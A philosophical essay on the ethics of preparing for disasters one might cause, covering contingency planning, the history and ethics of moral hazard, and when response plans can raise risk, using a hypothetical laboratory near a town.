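# The Ethics of Contingency Planning for Catastrophes One Might Cause

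## Preparing for a disaster one might cause

A contingency plan is a response prepared in advance for an event the planner hopes will not happen. Hospitals write them for epidemics, ports for hurricanes, and chemical plants for leaks. Hardly anyone objects to planning for a disaster that would come from outside, such as an earthquake. The ethics are harder when the planner's own later conduct could cause the disaster, as when a company stocks the antidote to a poison it manufactures, or a government rehearses the evacuation around a reactor it chose to build. Such planning might be a duty, a way of making a reckless activity look respectable, or both at once. The subject has no settled literature of its own, but philosophers of risk, economists of insurance, lawyers and climate researchers have each worked on parts of it, mostly for other purposes.

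Disaster agencies define contingency planning without regard to who causes the disaster, so their definitions cover a plan for one's own toxic leak as well as a plan for a flood. UNDRR's *Contingency planning* (2017), an entry in the official terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines it as analysing risks and making arrangements in advance so that responses are timely, effective and appropriate. The plan assigns roles and resources to particular people, and it needs regular updating and exercise. A companion entry, UNDRR's *Preparedness*, lists contingency planning alongside the stockpiling of equipment and supplies.

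### The laboratory and the town

For example, a laboratory near a town might store a dangerous agent that has a 2% chance of being released each year, and a release would kill 1,000 people. The laboratory could stop the work, make it safer, or prepare antidotes and an evacuation.

Multiplying the chance by the toll gives 20 expected deaths a year, but this is an average over many years in which nobody dies and a few in which 1,000 people do. If the chance stays at 2% and each year is independent of the last, the laboratory has about an 18% chance of at least one release in 10 years, and slightly more than a 50% chance in 35.

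Stopping the work or making it safer is prevention, which lowers the chance of a disaster, while antidotes and evacuation are response, which lowers the harm once a disaster has begun. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg draw a similar line for far larger catastrophes and add a further layer, resilience, meaning survivors' ability to hold out and rebuild. They point out that people can do some response work in advance. Buying an antidote today is still response, because it does nothing to keep the agent in the building. They also admit that the boundaries are not crisp. An alarm that seals the doors when it detects a leak, for example, could count as either prevention or response.

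Suppose that better seals would halve the yearly chance of a release, to 1%, while antidotes and evacuation would halve the death toll, to 500. Either measure would leave ten expected deaths a year. Professional risk analysts often use the word "risk" for this product of probability and harm. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) doubts that it can support the conclusions they draw from it. The usual defence of expected values is that chance evens out over many cases. For example, if compulsory seat belts mean 300 expected road deaths a year instead of 400, then about 100 people will be saved. Chance does not even out for a single laboratory with perhaps one release in a lifetime, so equal expected deaths do not settle whether it should choose the seals or the antidotes and evacuation. A regulator who oversees hundreds of laboratories has a stronger case for using expected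 values, since Hansson accepts the reasoning where one policy covers a large enough group of decisions.

### What sets this apart from an earthquake

A town on a fault line could adopt nearly the same emergency plan as a laboratory whose work might cause a disaster, with the same sirens, buses and hospital beds. But unlike the town, the laboratory controls the probability of the disaster, gains from the activity that creates the danger, and may bear little of the loss.

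A risk is self-created when the planner has control over it, meaning that its probability depends on what the planner later chooses to do. In *Risk and Responsibility*, the sociologist Anthony Giddens (1999) draws a related distinction between external risk, which strikes people from outside but regularly enough that insurers can predict it, and manufactured risk, which comes from human development, especially science and technology. Manufactured risk is a wider category than self-created risk, which requires the planner to be the one who creates the risk. For a family eating beef, mad cow disease was a manufactured risk but not a self-created one, because the family did not create it.

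Giddens adds that there is little history from which to calculate manufactured risks, which is a reason to be wary of the 2%. In a real laboratory, such a figure would usually be an estimate, and Hansson notes that for anyone outside the profession, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk.

The contrast with earthquakes is also only partial. A town cannot control whether an earthquake happens, but it has some control over how many people one kills, because it chooses where and how to build.

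It also matters who benefits from a risk and who bears it. Hansson describes a polluting plant in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total health risk. The neighbours bear all of the health risk but receive a much smaller share of the benefits. A calculation that compares only the totals does not account for this unequal distribution. Hansson writes that risks are "taken, run, or imposed", and that it makes a moral difference whether I risk my own life or yours to earn a fortune for myself. An earthquake does not impose a risk in this sense, because nobody gains by exposing others to it.

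Artificial intelligence raises the question because some companies that develop it say their own products could cause a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offered advanced AI as a possible example of an "unseen" risk, which a small group triggers without knowing of the potential harm. A developer that has announced the danger no longer fits that description. Its case is closer to what they call an "accident" risk, which people foresee but do not intend. Their examples include an engineered pathogen that escapes from an experiment despite safety precautions. Like the laboratory, the developer decides whether to continue and earns money by continuing, and most of the people exposed are outside the company.

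### The plain case for and the plain case against

The case for planning is that fewer people will be hurt. If the antidotes work, a release that would have killed 1,000 people kills 500. Even someone who thinks the laboratory's work is indefensible should want the town to have antidotes on the day of the release. Prevention sometimes fails even when people are careful, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that, for extinction risks, it is usually best to invest significantly in all the layers of defence. The case for planning assumes that the chance of a release stays at 2% once the antidotes are available, but moral hazard (the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else will bear part of the loss) could raise it.

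The case against such planning is that the planner could refrain from the dangerous activity. People on a fault line prepare because they cannot prevent the earthquake, but the laboratory can bring the 2% risk to zero by closing the project, and then nobody needs the antidotes. It seems wrong for a driver to keep a first-aid kit for the pedestrians he expects to hit while texting when he could put the phone away. The objection is weaker where no single party can remove the danger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe "commons" risks, in which many people knowingly contribute to the damage, and suggest that a failure to act together on global warming may be one. A household that gives up its car does not stop the warming. Even when the laboratory could stop, somebody still has to decide what should happen if it is not going to.

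### Who is planning

That objection applies only to a planner who can refrain, so it matters whether the plan belongs to the operator who creates the risk, the town exposed to it, or an outside doctor asked to help by one of them. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes that the analyst ask who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides. One person can hold several of these roles, and the analyst then looks for ethically problematic combinations. The laboratory's operator decides and benefits, but its managers are barely exposed unless they live in the town. This looks like the combination to worry about.

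The town is exposed to the laboratory's risks but does not decide whether to take them, though it may get some jobs in return. A town that buys antidotes therefore cannot be told that it could refrain from the dangerous activity instead, because there is little it could refrain from except being there. It may even have a duty to buy them. Zack (2006), in *Philosophy and Disaster*, counts chemical spills as disasters alongside earthquakes, and argues from social contract theory, on which government is justified by making people better off than they would be without it. A disaster that disables government leaves people in what she calls a second state of nature. Modern townspeople cannot live off the land or run their own water supply, so in her view government must prepare for probable disasters in the ways the public has proved unable to. Her argument applies whatever the disaster's origin.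 The town's position is more awkward if its council licensed the laboratory, because the council then shares in the decision and is partly an operator itself.

The doctor neither creates the risk nor is exposed to it, and she gains at most a fee. It is hard for her to judge whether her help will mainly protect the residents or mainly help the laboratory get its permit. Refusing on principle probably would not stop the work, and the residents may suffer without her help.

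### Three questions that run together

The arguments for and against planning mostly concern different questions: whether it is permissible to prepare, whether preparation makes the activity more permissible, and whether having prepared lessens blame afterwards. Someone could consistently think that the laboratory must stock antidotes, that it should nevertheless close, and that if it stays open and the agent escapes, the antidotes excuse very little.

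International lawyers have made preparing for a disaster one might cause an obligation, not just something one may do. The United Nations' *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) is a set of draft articles on lawful activities that risk significant harm across a border, including those with a low probability of disastrous harm. Article 3 requires the state where the activity takes place to take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm, or at least to minimise the risk. Article 16 requires the same state to develop contingency plans. These duties are separate, so a state with excellent evacuation plans would still breach the duty to prevent if its laboratories were poorly contained.

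A plan can have objectionable contents even when there is nothing wrong with planning. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one in 1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if the gas is vented, yet Hansson thinks a rational manager might decline to send him, out of fairness to him. Whoever writes a contingency plan for such a factory has to make that choice in advance, possibly without the repairman's knowledge.

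The United Nations draft gives preparation some weight in judging whether the activity itself is permissible. Article 10 lists the means available for preventing or repairing the harm among the factors for states to balance when they negotiate over a hazardous activity, along with the activity's importance and the possibility of doing it elsewhere or in another way. How much weight preparation deserves depends on what justifies imposing a risk at all. In his 2004 paper Hansson starts from a prima facie right, one that holds unless something overrides it, not to be exposed to risk through the actions of others. He then considers what could override it. If a greater total benefit were enough, every life the antidotes save would count directly in the laboratory's favour, but so would the profits of people who live far away. If each exposed person had to gain more than she risks from that very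 activity, the rule would forbid almost all car traffic. He provisionally settles on allowing a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. By that standard, antidotes improve the residents' position but do not justify the risk on their own, because a laboratory that cuts the toll to 500 and keeps all the gains has not yet given the residents a fair share. Much depends on what "equitable" means, and Hansson says himself that the rule needs specifying.

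A more exact answer comes from the idea of residual obligations, the duties that remain with someone who imposes a risk on others. Hansson and Peterson (2001), in *Rights, risks, and residual obligations*, sort these duties into five kinds: compensation, communication, improvement, the search for knowledge, and a fitting attitude. They argue that conscientiously meeting these duties is an essential part of what makes it acceptable to expose others to risk. Peterson and Hansson (2004), in *On the application of rights-based moral theories to siting controversies*, apply the same list to disputes over building risky plants near people's homes, a case very close to that of the laboratory and the town. Stocking antidotes fits fairly naturally under the duty to improve, and telling residents the evacuation route under the duty to communicate, though the list does not name preparing a response.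 If that is right, preparation is necessary for the laboratory's work to be acceptable but not necessarily sufficient, since a laboratory that has antidotes may still be wrong to store the agent.

People assign blame after the outcome is known, so luck affects it. Hansson describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single very heavy transport, despite a 50% risk of collapse. The bridge holds. Concluding from this that she acted rightly offends common moral intuition, and judging acts by their outcomes would leave people unable to know beforehand what they ought to do. The laboratory has about a 55% chance of getting through thirty years without a release, so a clean record would be little evidence of whether it was right to run the risk or to go without a plan.

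If the release happens and the antidotes save 500 people, the laboratory is still responsible for the other 500 deaths in what Giddens identifies as the original sense of the word, being the author of an event. He distinguishes this from acting accountably, which a laboratory with a plan does better than one without, and from liability, which determines who pays. The plan may also be used against the laboratory, because a stock of antidotes is good evidence that it foresaw the release. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the directors to put nothing in writing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that the prospect of blame gives people a reason to avoid risky activities but often also a motive for concealment, which can create or aggravate the risk. If a court treated every contingency plan as an admission of guilt, other laboratories would have a reason not to write one.

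## Moral hazard and whether it is a moral fault

A laboratory that has antidotes could become careless because it has them, which is an example of moral hazard. Most economists who use the term deny that they mean a vice, though it sounds like one. Someone who objects to a contingency plan on grounds of moral hazard might be predicting how people will behave, accusing them of wrongdoing, or doing both without noticing the difference.

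### From bad character to incentives

In *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (1996), the legal scholar Tom Baker traces the term "moral hazard" to an 1862 American guide for fire insurers. Insurers already spoke of physical hazards, such as wooden walls, that made a fire more likely or more costly. A moral hazard was a person whose character had the same effect, or a situation that might tempt even an honest person. In 1867 Aetna told its agents to consider the moral hazard before anything else, and to ask whether an applicant was quarrelsome, disliked, new to the area, short of money or stuck with stock that nobody would buy. It also warned them against insuring property for too much, because an owner who could profit from a fire had a motive to start one.

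Insurers charged the owner of a wooden house a higher premium, but they were supposed to refuse to insure an applicant of doubtful character at any price. Baker doubts that the figures justified this. Insurers had no reliable way to find out whether turning such people away reduced their losses, and the people they had in mind were mostly those whom respectable opinion already distrusted. One trade paper of 1907 applied the idea to Jews. Baker thinks the rule helped insurers answer critics who saw insurance as a form of gambling or an encouragement to crime.

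The word "moral" may also have had a more technical sense. McCaffrey (2017), in *The morals of moral hazard*, reports that the early statisticians known as moral scientists used it for people's subjective estimates of risk, and that insurers conflated this meaning with the ordinary one.

Economists took up the term in the 1960s and dropped most of the suspicion attached to it. In *Uncertainty and Medical Care*, a 1963 study of the market for health care, Kenneth Arrow described the problem as "the effect of insurance on incentives". Ideally, people would insure only against events outside their control, but in practice nobody can completely separate those events from the ones people influence. Carelessness makes a fire somewhat more likely, and the cost of an illness depends partly on which doctor the patient chooses and how freely that doctor prescribes. Arrow made this point without attacking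 patients. He thought the case for insurance was overwhelming and wanted the government to provide it where the market did not.

### Arrow and Pauly

Five years later the economist Mark Pauly objected to the moral overtones. *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short account from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute (Penn LDI), quotes his claim that the extra medical care insured people seek is "a result not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior".

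For example, 100 people might share an insurance fund, and each might be offered an extra treatment that costs £100 and is worth £40 to the patient. Nobody would buy it with his own money. With insurance, each person's share of his own bill is only £1, so he has the treatment. Everyone else does the same, and each ends up paying £100 in extra premiums for something worth £40. They would all be better off if they all declined the treatment, but nobody gains by declining alone. Pauly concluded that some medical expenses should go uninsured even if everybody dislikes risk.

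Arrow's reply agreed that complete insurance is no longer the best arrangement once it affects how much medical care people use. But he did not agree that this settled the moral question, because an act can be both rational and treacherous. His example was Judas Iscariot, who profited from his betrayal. Arrow thought that a successful economy depends on people honoring the trust others place in them, even when they could gain by cheating.

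Arrow is right that a rational act is not necessarily innocent, but his example of Judas may not tell us much about patients. Judas betrayed someone who trusted him, whereas a patient who sees the doctor twice instead of once has probably betrayed nobody, unless he had some understanding with the other policyholders that he would hold back. The exchange between Arrow and Pauly leaves open whether he owed them that restraint. According to Baker, later economists mostly followed Pauly and wrote about incentives without mentioning character.

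Arrow and Pauly were also mainly discussing different behaviour from the kind that worries the laboratory's neighbours. Economists distinguish *ex ante* moral hazard, which is taking less care to prevent a loss, from *ex post* moral hazard, which is spending more on recovery after a loss. Extra visits to the doctor are *ex post*, while leaving a worn seal in place because there are antidotes in the cupboard would be *ex ante*. Baker reads the research as showing that insurance affects how people recover from losses more than how they prevent them. The philosopher Will Braynen (2013), in *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards*, cites a large American experiment by the RAND Corporation in which paying more of their own medical costs did not lead people to smoke less or lose weight. So the fact that insured patients use more medicine is weak evidence that antidotes would make a laboratory careless.

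### What counts as moral hazard

Moral hazard arises only when someone who can affect the chance or size of a loss takes more risk or less care because someone else will bear part of the loss.

Suppose a shop worth £100,000 has a 2% chance of burning down each year, and a night watchman who costs £600 a year would halve that chance. An uninsured owner should hire the watchman, because doing so reduces expected losses by £1,000 a year. If an insurer covers half of any loss, the owner's saving falls to £500 a year, so he dismisses the watchman.

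In general, suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* by *d*, and the owner bears a share *s* of the loss. An owner who considers only his own expected costs will take the precaution when *c* < *sdL*, but it is worth taking for everyone together whenever *c* < *dL*. Moral hazard affects the precautions whose cost falls between *sdL* and *dL*. For this shop, those are the ones that halve the risk and cost between £500 and £1,000.

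Baker points out that this reasoning assumes that money fully makes up for the loss, that the owner controls what happens, and that the insurer pays the same however careless he was. An owner whose children sleep above the shop will probably keep the watchman, whatever the policy would pay.

Moral hazard is easy to confuse with risk compensation, which is taking more risk because one feels safer, whoever bears the loss. A cyclist who rides faster because he is wearing a helmet is an example, even if he endangers only himself. Braynen compares insured people to someone who handles an object less carefully because it seems less fragile, and suggests that both reactions can be natural. The psychology may well be similar, but if I drop an object I own, nobody else bears the loss.

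Insurers use "morale hazard" for carelessness without calculation. A shopkeeper with a fire policy might get out of the habit of checking the stove without ever thinking about what the insurer would pay. Nineteenth-century insurers did not make this distinction, and Aetna's guide mentioned carelessness and roguery together. The distinction affects what we can accuse the shopkeeper of, since he may be negligent but is not exploiting anybody. A laboratory whose staff gradually stop noticing a faulty alarm is more like this shopkeeper than like the owner who sacks his watchman.

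In the Samaritan's dilemma, which the economist James Buchanan named in the 1970s, a helper's known willingness to help changes what the helped person does, even without insurance. For example, a mother might want her grown-up son to live within his means but would sooner pay his debts than see him evicted. He knows this, so he overspends. She could threaten to stop paying, but he has no reason to believe her. The town could end up in the mother's position if it bought the antidotes itself and the laboratory then put off replacing its seals. The town would be even less able to refuse help, because it would be rescuing its own residents.

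### Is it wrong in itself?

Benjamin Hale's *Moral Hazards* (2005) gives the fullest philosophical defence of the view that moral hazard is not a moral fault. Hale begins with Hurricane Katrina, after which some commentators complained that levees, flood insurance and federal relief had encouraged people to live in places such as New Orleans, much of which lies below sea level. He accepts that such programmes change incentives, but denies that responding to those incentives is inherently wrong. He considers three charges that might make it wrong, namely deception, cheating and stealing, and rejects each.

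Charges of deception, cheating and stealing often fail. Suppose a family buys a house on the coast because it can get flood insurance there. The family has not deceived the insurer, which knows where the house is. It has not cheated, because the scheme is open to people who live on the coast. If the house floods and the family collects, it is not stealing, because the insurer agreed to pay in that event. A family that hid an earlier flood from the insurer would be deceiving it, but the wrong would then be the lie, whether or not the family went on to take every possible precaution.

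Hale argues by elimination, so Braynen objects that his argument works only if his list of charges is complete. Braynen thinks Hale is probably right about deception, cheating and stealing, but that moral hazard still isn't morally neutral. He compares it to power, which, unlike domination, can be legitimate but isn't neutral because it always requires a justification. Braynen thinks the same is true of moral hazard because it passes the costs of people's actions to others. If people are responsible by default for those costs, they need a justification for passing them on. Braynen does not insist on this premise about responsibility, only that people who accept it cannot call moral hazard neutral.

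In one of Braynen's examples, two friends start a business insuring phones. They know that four in 100 uninsured phones break by accident, and they set prices that would cover five. Their customers become less careful once insured, eight phones in 100 break, and the business closes. Nobody lied to the friends or set out to exploit them, but someone still has to explain why they should bear the cost. A good explanation may be that they took on the risk voluntarily and could have found out how insured people behave. Braynen thinks that voluntary, informed agreement often justifies moral hazard between private parties.

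He also describes a case in which justice requires moral hazard. Suppose that all children are entitled to play school sports, but parents in poor families let their children play only when they have medical insurance. Insurance then leads to more injuries because it lets more children do what they are entitled to do. Braynen concludes from cases like this that insured people have no general duty to be as careful as they would have been without insurance. He is more troubled by markets in which only some customers become careless, though he is more tentative about them. An insurer cannot always tell a careful driver from a lucky one, so careful drivers end up paying for careless ones.

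Hale and Braynen disagree less than they seem to. Hale could probably accept that moral hazard needs some justification, as a factory's noise does when it disturbs the neighbours, and still hold that it is not inherently wrong. They disagree mainly about who has to make the argument. Hale expects the critic to show that something is wrong, whereas Braynen expects whoever shifted the burden to justify doing so. Braynen's rule seems better when the people who bear the burden never had a chance to refuse it.

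McCaffrey concludes that the moral problem in moral hazard is the violation of property rights. He relies on the "title-transfer" theory, which treats a contract as a transfer of property rights rather than an exchange of promises. On this theory, an insurance policy transfers money to the customer on the condition that a certain kind of loss occurs. If the policy covers accidental fires and a shopkeeper burns down his own shop, the money he collects never became his. If he merely stopped checking the stove and an accidental fire results, the money is his, unless the policy required him to check. The same carelessness could therefore violate the insurer's rights under one policy and be blameless under another.

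This gives clear answers when the terms are clear. But no insurer can list every precaution, and someone has to decide what the two sides intended about the ones the policy leaves out. Contracts also settle only what the parties owe each other. In another of Braynen's examples, an insurer covers 100 drivers who never drink and drive, and half of them start doing so once they have insurance. Pedestrians would have grounds to complain even if the policy had expressly covered drunk driving and the insurer had none.

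### The laboratory buys no insurance

The people who live near the laboratory are in much the same position as those pedestrians. The laboratory does not buy insurance when it stocks antidotes, since nobody receives a premium or agrees to bear a loss, and there are no policy conditions to break. Any liability insurance it holds is a separate arrangement. So the questions that decide the insurance cases, such as whether the customer misled the insurer or whether the insurer understood the odds, do not arise.

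The laboratory decides how careful to be, but the town suffers most of the harm. A laboratory that loses little when residents die has a reason to skimp on seals, whether or not it has bought antidotes. Preparing a response could also make the laboratory, or others, more willing to run the risk. This is the moral hazard of planning. It only partly resembles the moral hazard of insurance, because antidotes reduce the harm itself, while insurance moves the cost to someone else.

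Suppose the laboratory does become less careful once it has antidotes, and the yearly chance of a release rises from 2% to 3%. With antidotes, a release kills 500 people instead of 1,000, so the town's expected deaths fall from 20 a year to 15. They would have fallen to ten if the laboratory had stayed as careful as before. Has the laboratory wronged the residents, even though they are safer than they used to be?

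One possible answer comes from Braynen's discussion of "over-insurance", where he considers measuring the extra risk against what the person would have done without the insurance. The laboratory's baseline would then be 2%, and it would have to justify five expected deaths a year even though the total has fallen. This seems right if the laboratory owed the town the antidotes anyway, as Hansson and Peterson's residual duty of improvement may imply, because fulfilling that duty would not entitle it to impose a new risk. It would be different if the residents had knowingly accepted the extra 1% in return for the antidotes.

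Without the residents' agreement, the laboratory needs another justification. It may have one if it makes a vaccine that the residents need and antidotes make it reasonable to produce larger batches. The case then begins to resemble the one about school sports, which it would not if the only gain were saving money on maintenance. Either way, the answer depends on the ethics of imposing risk on others, including Hansson's question of whether the risk belongs to an equitable system that works to the residents' advantage. The concept of moral hazard helps predict that the extra risk will appear, but it isn't needed to judge whether imposing that risk is justified.

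### When moral hazard counts as an objection

A critic who cites moral hazard against the antidotes therefore first has to show that the laboratory will probably take more risk if it has the antidotes than if it doesn't. An incentive to take more risk isn't enough evidence, because people often fail to respond to incentives of this kind. Current carelessness isn't enough either, since the laboratory might have been careless without the antidotes.

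The extra loss must also fall on people who have not agreed to bear it. Suppose the only people in danger were scientists who knew the odds and chose the work. If they took less care because they had antidotes, that would be risk compensation. They might be foolish, but they would not be wronging anyone else. The extra risk must also be unjustified, and the vaccine might justify it.

If the critic can show all of this, he has shown that the laboratory would be wrong to become careless. To object to the antidotes themselves, he also has to show that the residents would be better off without them, or that having them is wrong for some other reason. And he has to explain why a regulator could not let the laboratory keep the antidotes and make it replace the seals.

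Baker complains that politicians and commentators have used moral hazard to argue that the way to help the poor, the sick and the injured is to help them less. He thinks this exaggerates how much insurance changes behaviour and ignores how little control people often have over their misfortunes. The argument is even weaker against antidotes. Those who want to cut welfare can at least say that they hope to change the behaviour of the people who lose the help. But if the town goes without antidotes so that the laboratory will be more careful, and there is a release anyway, the dead will mostly be residents.

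## How a response plan can make disaster more likely or worse

The town would be better off without antidotes only if having them made a release likelier or deadlier by enough to outweigh the lives they save. This could happen because the laboratory's staff feel safer, because money goes to antidotes instead of seals, because a regulator permits work it would otherwise refuse, or because other people take more risks. Each of these would leave different evidence, so critics can specify which they mean and look for it.

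### Feeling safer

Staff who know about the antidotes might worry less, and so check the seals every other week instead of every week, or grow larger batches. The maintenance log would look the same whether this was risk compensation or moral hazard.

Releases are too rare for a count of them to reveal the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% a year, by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would have to observe nearly 4,000 laboratory-years with antidotes and as many without. Missed inspections and small leaks are better evidence because they are far more common. Comparing similar laboratories that received antidotes at different times would help identify the cause. If inspections drop off at each laboratory soon after its own delivery, and only where managers told the staff about it, the antidotes are probably responsible. A drop at every laboratory in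 the same year probably has another cause.

Preparing for a disaster can also remind people that it might happen. *The Hazard of Environmental Morality* describes a German experiment in which people who had heard about solar geoengineering (a proposed way to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight) were, if anything, slightly more willing to pay to offset their own carbon emissions. So critics cannot assume that hearing about a plan will make people complacent.

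### Dikes and stockpiles

A laboratory might also neglect prevention without feeling any safer, because it has one safety budget and the antidotes use up half of it. Its accounts would then show spending on response going up, spending on prevention going down, and the total hardly changing.

It may be sensible for a laboratory with a response plan to spend somewhat less on prevention. Suppose a release would kill 1,000 people, and better seals would cut the chance of one from 2% to 1% a year. The seals would save an expected ten lives a year. If antidotes reduced the death toll to 500, the same seals would save only five, so a laboratory that then decided against the most expensive seals wouldn't necessarily be making a mistake.

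The economics paper *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) explains how the shift could go much too far. It studies how governments prepare for wars, epidemics and other national emergencies, and it comes closest to a theory of the moral hazard of planning, which it calls "self-inflicted moral hazard". Its example is an island that floods every other year and loses the same amount each time. Six-foot dikes would reduce the floods to one every six years, and 15-foot dikes to one every 11 years. The island can also store food in dry years to eat in flood years. With dikes, it can set aside less food each dry year, because it has more dry years in which to fill the stores.

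For example, each flood might destroy 66 tonnes of food, and the islanders might store just enough to eat equally well every year. In each dry year, they would have to store 33 tonnes without dikes, 11 tonnes with six-foot dikes, and six tonnes with 15-foot dikes.

Suppose that one ministry runs the stores and another builds the dikes. The dike ministry asks how much worse off people are in a flood year than in a dry one. Because of the stores, they are no worse off, so the ministry concludes that preventing floods is worth nothing and builds no dikes. The islanders go on giving up 33 tonnes a year, when six-foot dikes would have let them keep 22 of those tonnes, minus whatever the dikes required. The dike ministry wrongly treated the yearly contribution to the stores as fixed, when dikes would have lowered it.

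Ihori and McGuire blame poor information and poor coordination, not any attempt by people on the island to shift their losses onto someone else. They argue that the problem remains even if each extra tonne in the stores does less good than the one before. They conclude that governments generally give too much attention to measures like the stores and too little to making disaster less likely.

That conclusion rests on a model rather than on records of government spending. The most extreme result, in which the island builds no dikes, also requires the stores to make up for the whole loss, which antidotes can't do. A year with 500 deaths is still much worse than a year with none, so even a short-sighted manager has a reason to buy seals. But a milder form of the mistake is easy to imagine if different departments are responsible for seals and antidotes. One test would be to put the same department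 in charge of both. If spending on seals then rose, the separation was probably part of the problem.

### Getting permission

A regulator might license the laboratory because it has an evacuation plan. Past decisions would show whether this happens, for example if a laboratory was refused a licence and then got one by adding a plan without improving its seals. A regulator can reasonably count a plan in the laboratory's favour, because a release would kill fewer people if the plan worked. But it would be a mistake to do so when nobody has tested the plan, and some operators may write plans only to get a licence.

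A response plan can also lead voters to accept a dangerous action, or at least stop objecting to it. That fear led to a dispute over hospital beds in the early 1980s. The US Department of Defense had asked civilian hospitals to promise 50 to 80 beds each for soldiers wounded in a war overseas, in case military and veterans' hospitals ran out of room. According to *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care*, an article from the Association of the United States Army, the military had only 18,000 beds of its own and wanted another 50,000.

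Several hospitals refused to take part. In *The Hospital Response*, the Catholic theologian Gerald Coleman (1982) recounts that two Californian hospitals withdrew from earlier agreements, and that the Sisters of Mercy of Burlingame told the health facilities they sponsored not to sign. The Sisters expected a conventional war to escalate to nuclear weapons, and thought that signing would foster the illusion that nuclear war was an ethical option. The University of California also declined, but its reasons were state privacy law and the emergency programmes its hospitals already had. Coleman sided with the objectors and concluded that the scheme "subtly encourages preparations for a war of catastrophic proportions".

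Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1982) reported that both sides sent statements to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Defense officials denied that the beds were for victims of a nuclear war, although one accepted that a conventional war could escalate to a nuclear one. J. Alexander McMahon, president of the American Hospital Association, called the belief that refusing to take part could deter nuclear war "a position I cannot understand".

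As McMahon argued, a president deciding whether to go to war is unlikely to be swayed by 80 beds in Daly City. The objectors could answer that many hospitals were refusing together and that their main worry was public opinion. To support that answer, they needed evidence that people who heard about the beds became more willing to accept a war, or that officials cited the beds when arguing for one. Coleman relies instead on the impression the scheme gives the public and on the officials' admission that a war might escalate. That admission shows how terrible the war could be, but it doesn't show that reserving beds would make war more likely.

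The possible harm from refusing was easier to see. AUSA warned that thousands of wounded soldiers might die untreated. Those soldiers would have had little more say in whether the war began than the town's residents have over the laboratory.

### Rivals and successors

A response plan may lead people who had no part in writing it to take more risks. If a laboratory director buys antidotes for a town because she fears a release, a second company might open a laboratory nearby because it thinks the town can now cope with one. Or the director might retire, and a successor who doesn't share her fear might rely on the antidotes and be less careful. To detect these effects, researchers would have to study people who did not write the plan. They might find that new laboratories cluster in towns with antidotes, or that a laboratory's standards slip after a change of director rather than after the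 antidotes arrive.

If the antidotes would save 30% of the people a release would otherwise kill, expected deaths from one laboratory fall from 20 a year to 14. If a second laboratory with the same 2% risk then opens because the town has antidotes, expected deaths rise to 28. Each company can truthfully say that the antidotes make its own laboratory less deadly, but the town is worse off than it was with one laboratory and no antidotes.

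Countries face a version of this problem when they share the benefits of preparation. Ihori and McGuire find that one ally can end up providing all the prevention and response while the other contributes nothing and still gains. The government that contributes nothing would probably look relaxed about the risk because its ally is paying for the protection.

### How much extra risk a plan can bear

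All four channels raise the probability of a disaster, so it is useful to know how much of an increase a plan can bear before it does more harm than good. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a release without the plan, *p′* the chance with it, *L* the number of people a release would kill without a plan, and *r* the fraction of those deaths that the plan prevents. Expected deaths are *pL* without the plan and *p′*(1 − *r*)*L* with it. Leaving aside what the plan costs, it reduces expected deaths only while

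*p′*/*p* < 1/(1 − *r*).

The size of the disaster cancels out, so the same limit applies to a leak that would kill ten people and one that would kill 10,000. For the laboratory, where *p* is 2% and *L* is 1,000, a plan that prevents 30% of the deaths cuts the expected toll from 20 a year to 14. The toll returns to 20 if the chance of a release rises to about 2.86%.

| Share of deaths prevented | Expected deaths a year if the chance stays at 2% | Chance of release at which the gain is gone |
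|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2.11% |
| 10% | 18 | 2.22% |
| 30% | 14 | 2.86% |
| 50% | 10 | 4% |
| 90% | 2 | 20% |

A plan that barely reduces deaths is worth having only if it adds almost no risk. If it prevents only 5% of the deaths, a rise in the chance of a release from 2% to 2.11% is enough to cancel the benefit, and nobody could detect a rise that small from a record of releases. A plan that prevents 90% of the deaths still helps unless a release becomes ten times as likely, and the laboratory's neighbours would probably notice an increase that large.

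The result also depends on what would have happened without the plan. If the regulator would have refused a licence without it, the chance of a release would have been zero, and no plan could reduce expected deaths below that. A plan that prevents 30% of the deaths would then add 14 expected deaths a year instead of removing six. An operator and a critic can therefore agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the plan saves lives.

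Overrating a plan is especially dangerous because it can lead the laboratory's managers to take on more extra risk than the plan offsets. If they expect the plan to prevent half of the deaths, they might let the chance of a release rise to 3.5%, since they would calculate that expected deaths would still fall, to 17.5 a year. If the plan actually prevents only 30%, expected deaths rise to 24.5 a year. The town would have been safer with no plan, or with the same plan if the managers had expected less of it.

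Even a correct total of expected deaths doesn't show how a plan changes the risk to different groups. For example, 200 of the 1,000 people a release would kill might be small children, who cannot take the antidote, while the antidote would save 300 of the 800 adults. If the chance of a release then rises from 2% to 2.5% a year, total expected deaths fall from 20 a year to 17.5. Adult deaths fall from 16 to 12.5, but deaths among the children, whom the plan does not help, rise from four to five. The calculation also leaves out whatever the laboratory earns from its larger batches, so it doesn't show whether the children's parents get anything in return.

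### The doomed rock climber

Safety measures can also make a disaster bigger. If a levee encourages people to build behind it, for example, more houses are lost when it fails. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make a much more general argument of this kind in *AI safety*. They assume that artificial intelligence threatens humanity's existence, and argue that some efforts to make it safe would then make matters worse.

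Their analogy is a rock climber who you are completely convinced will fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not keep her from eventually falling. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, but a fall from much higher would kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

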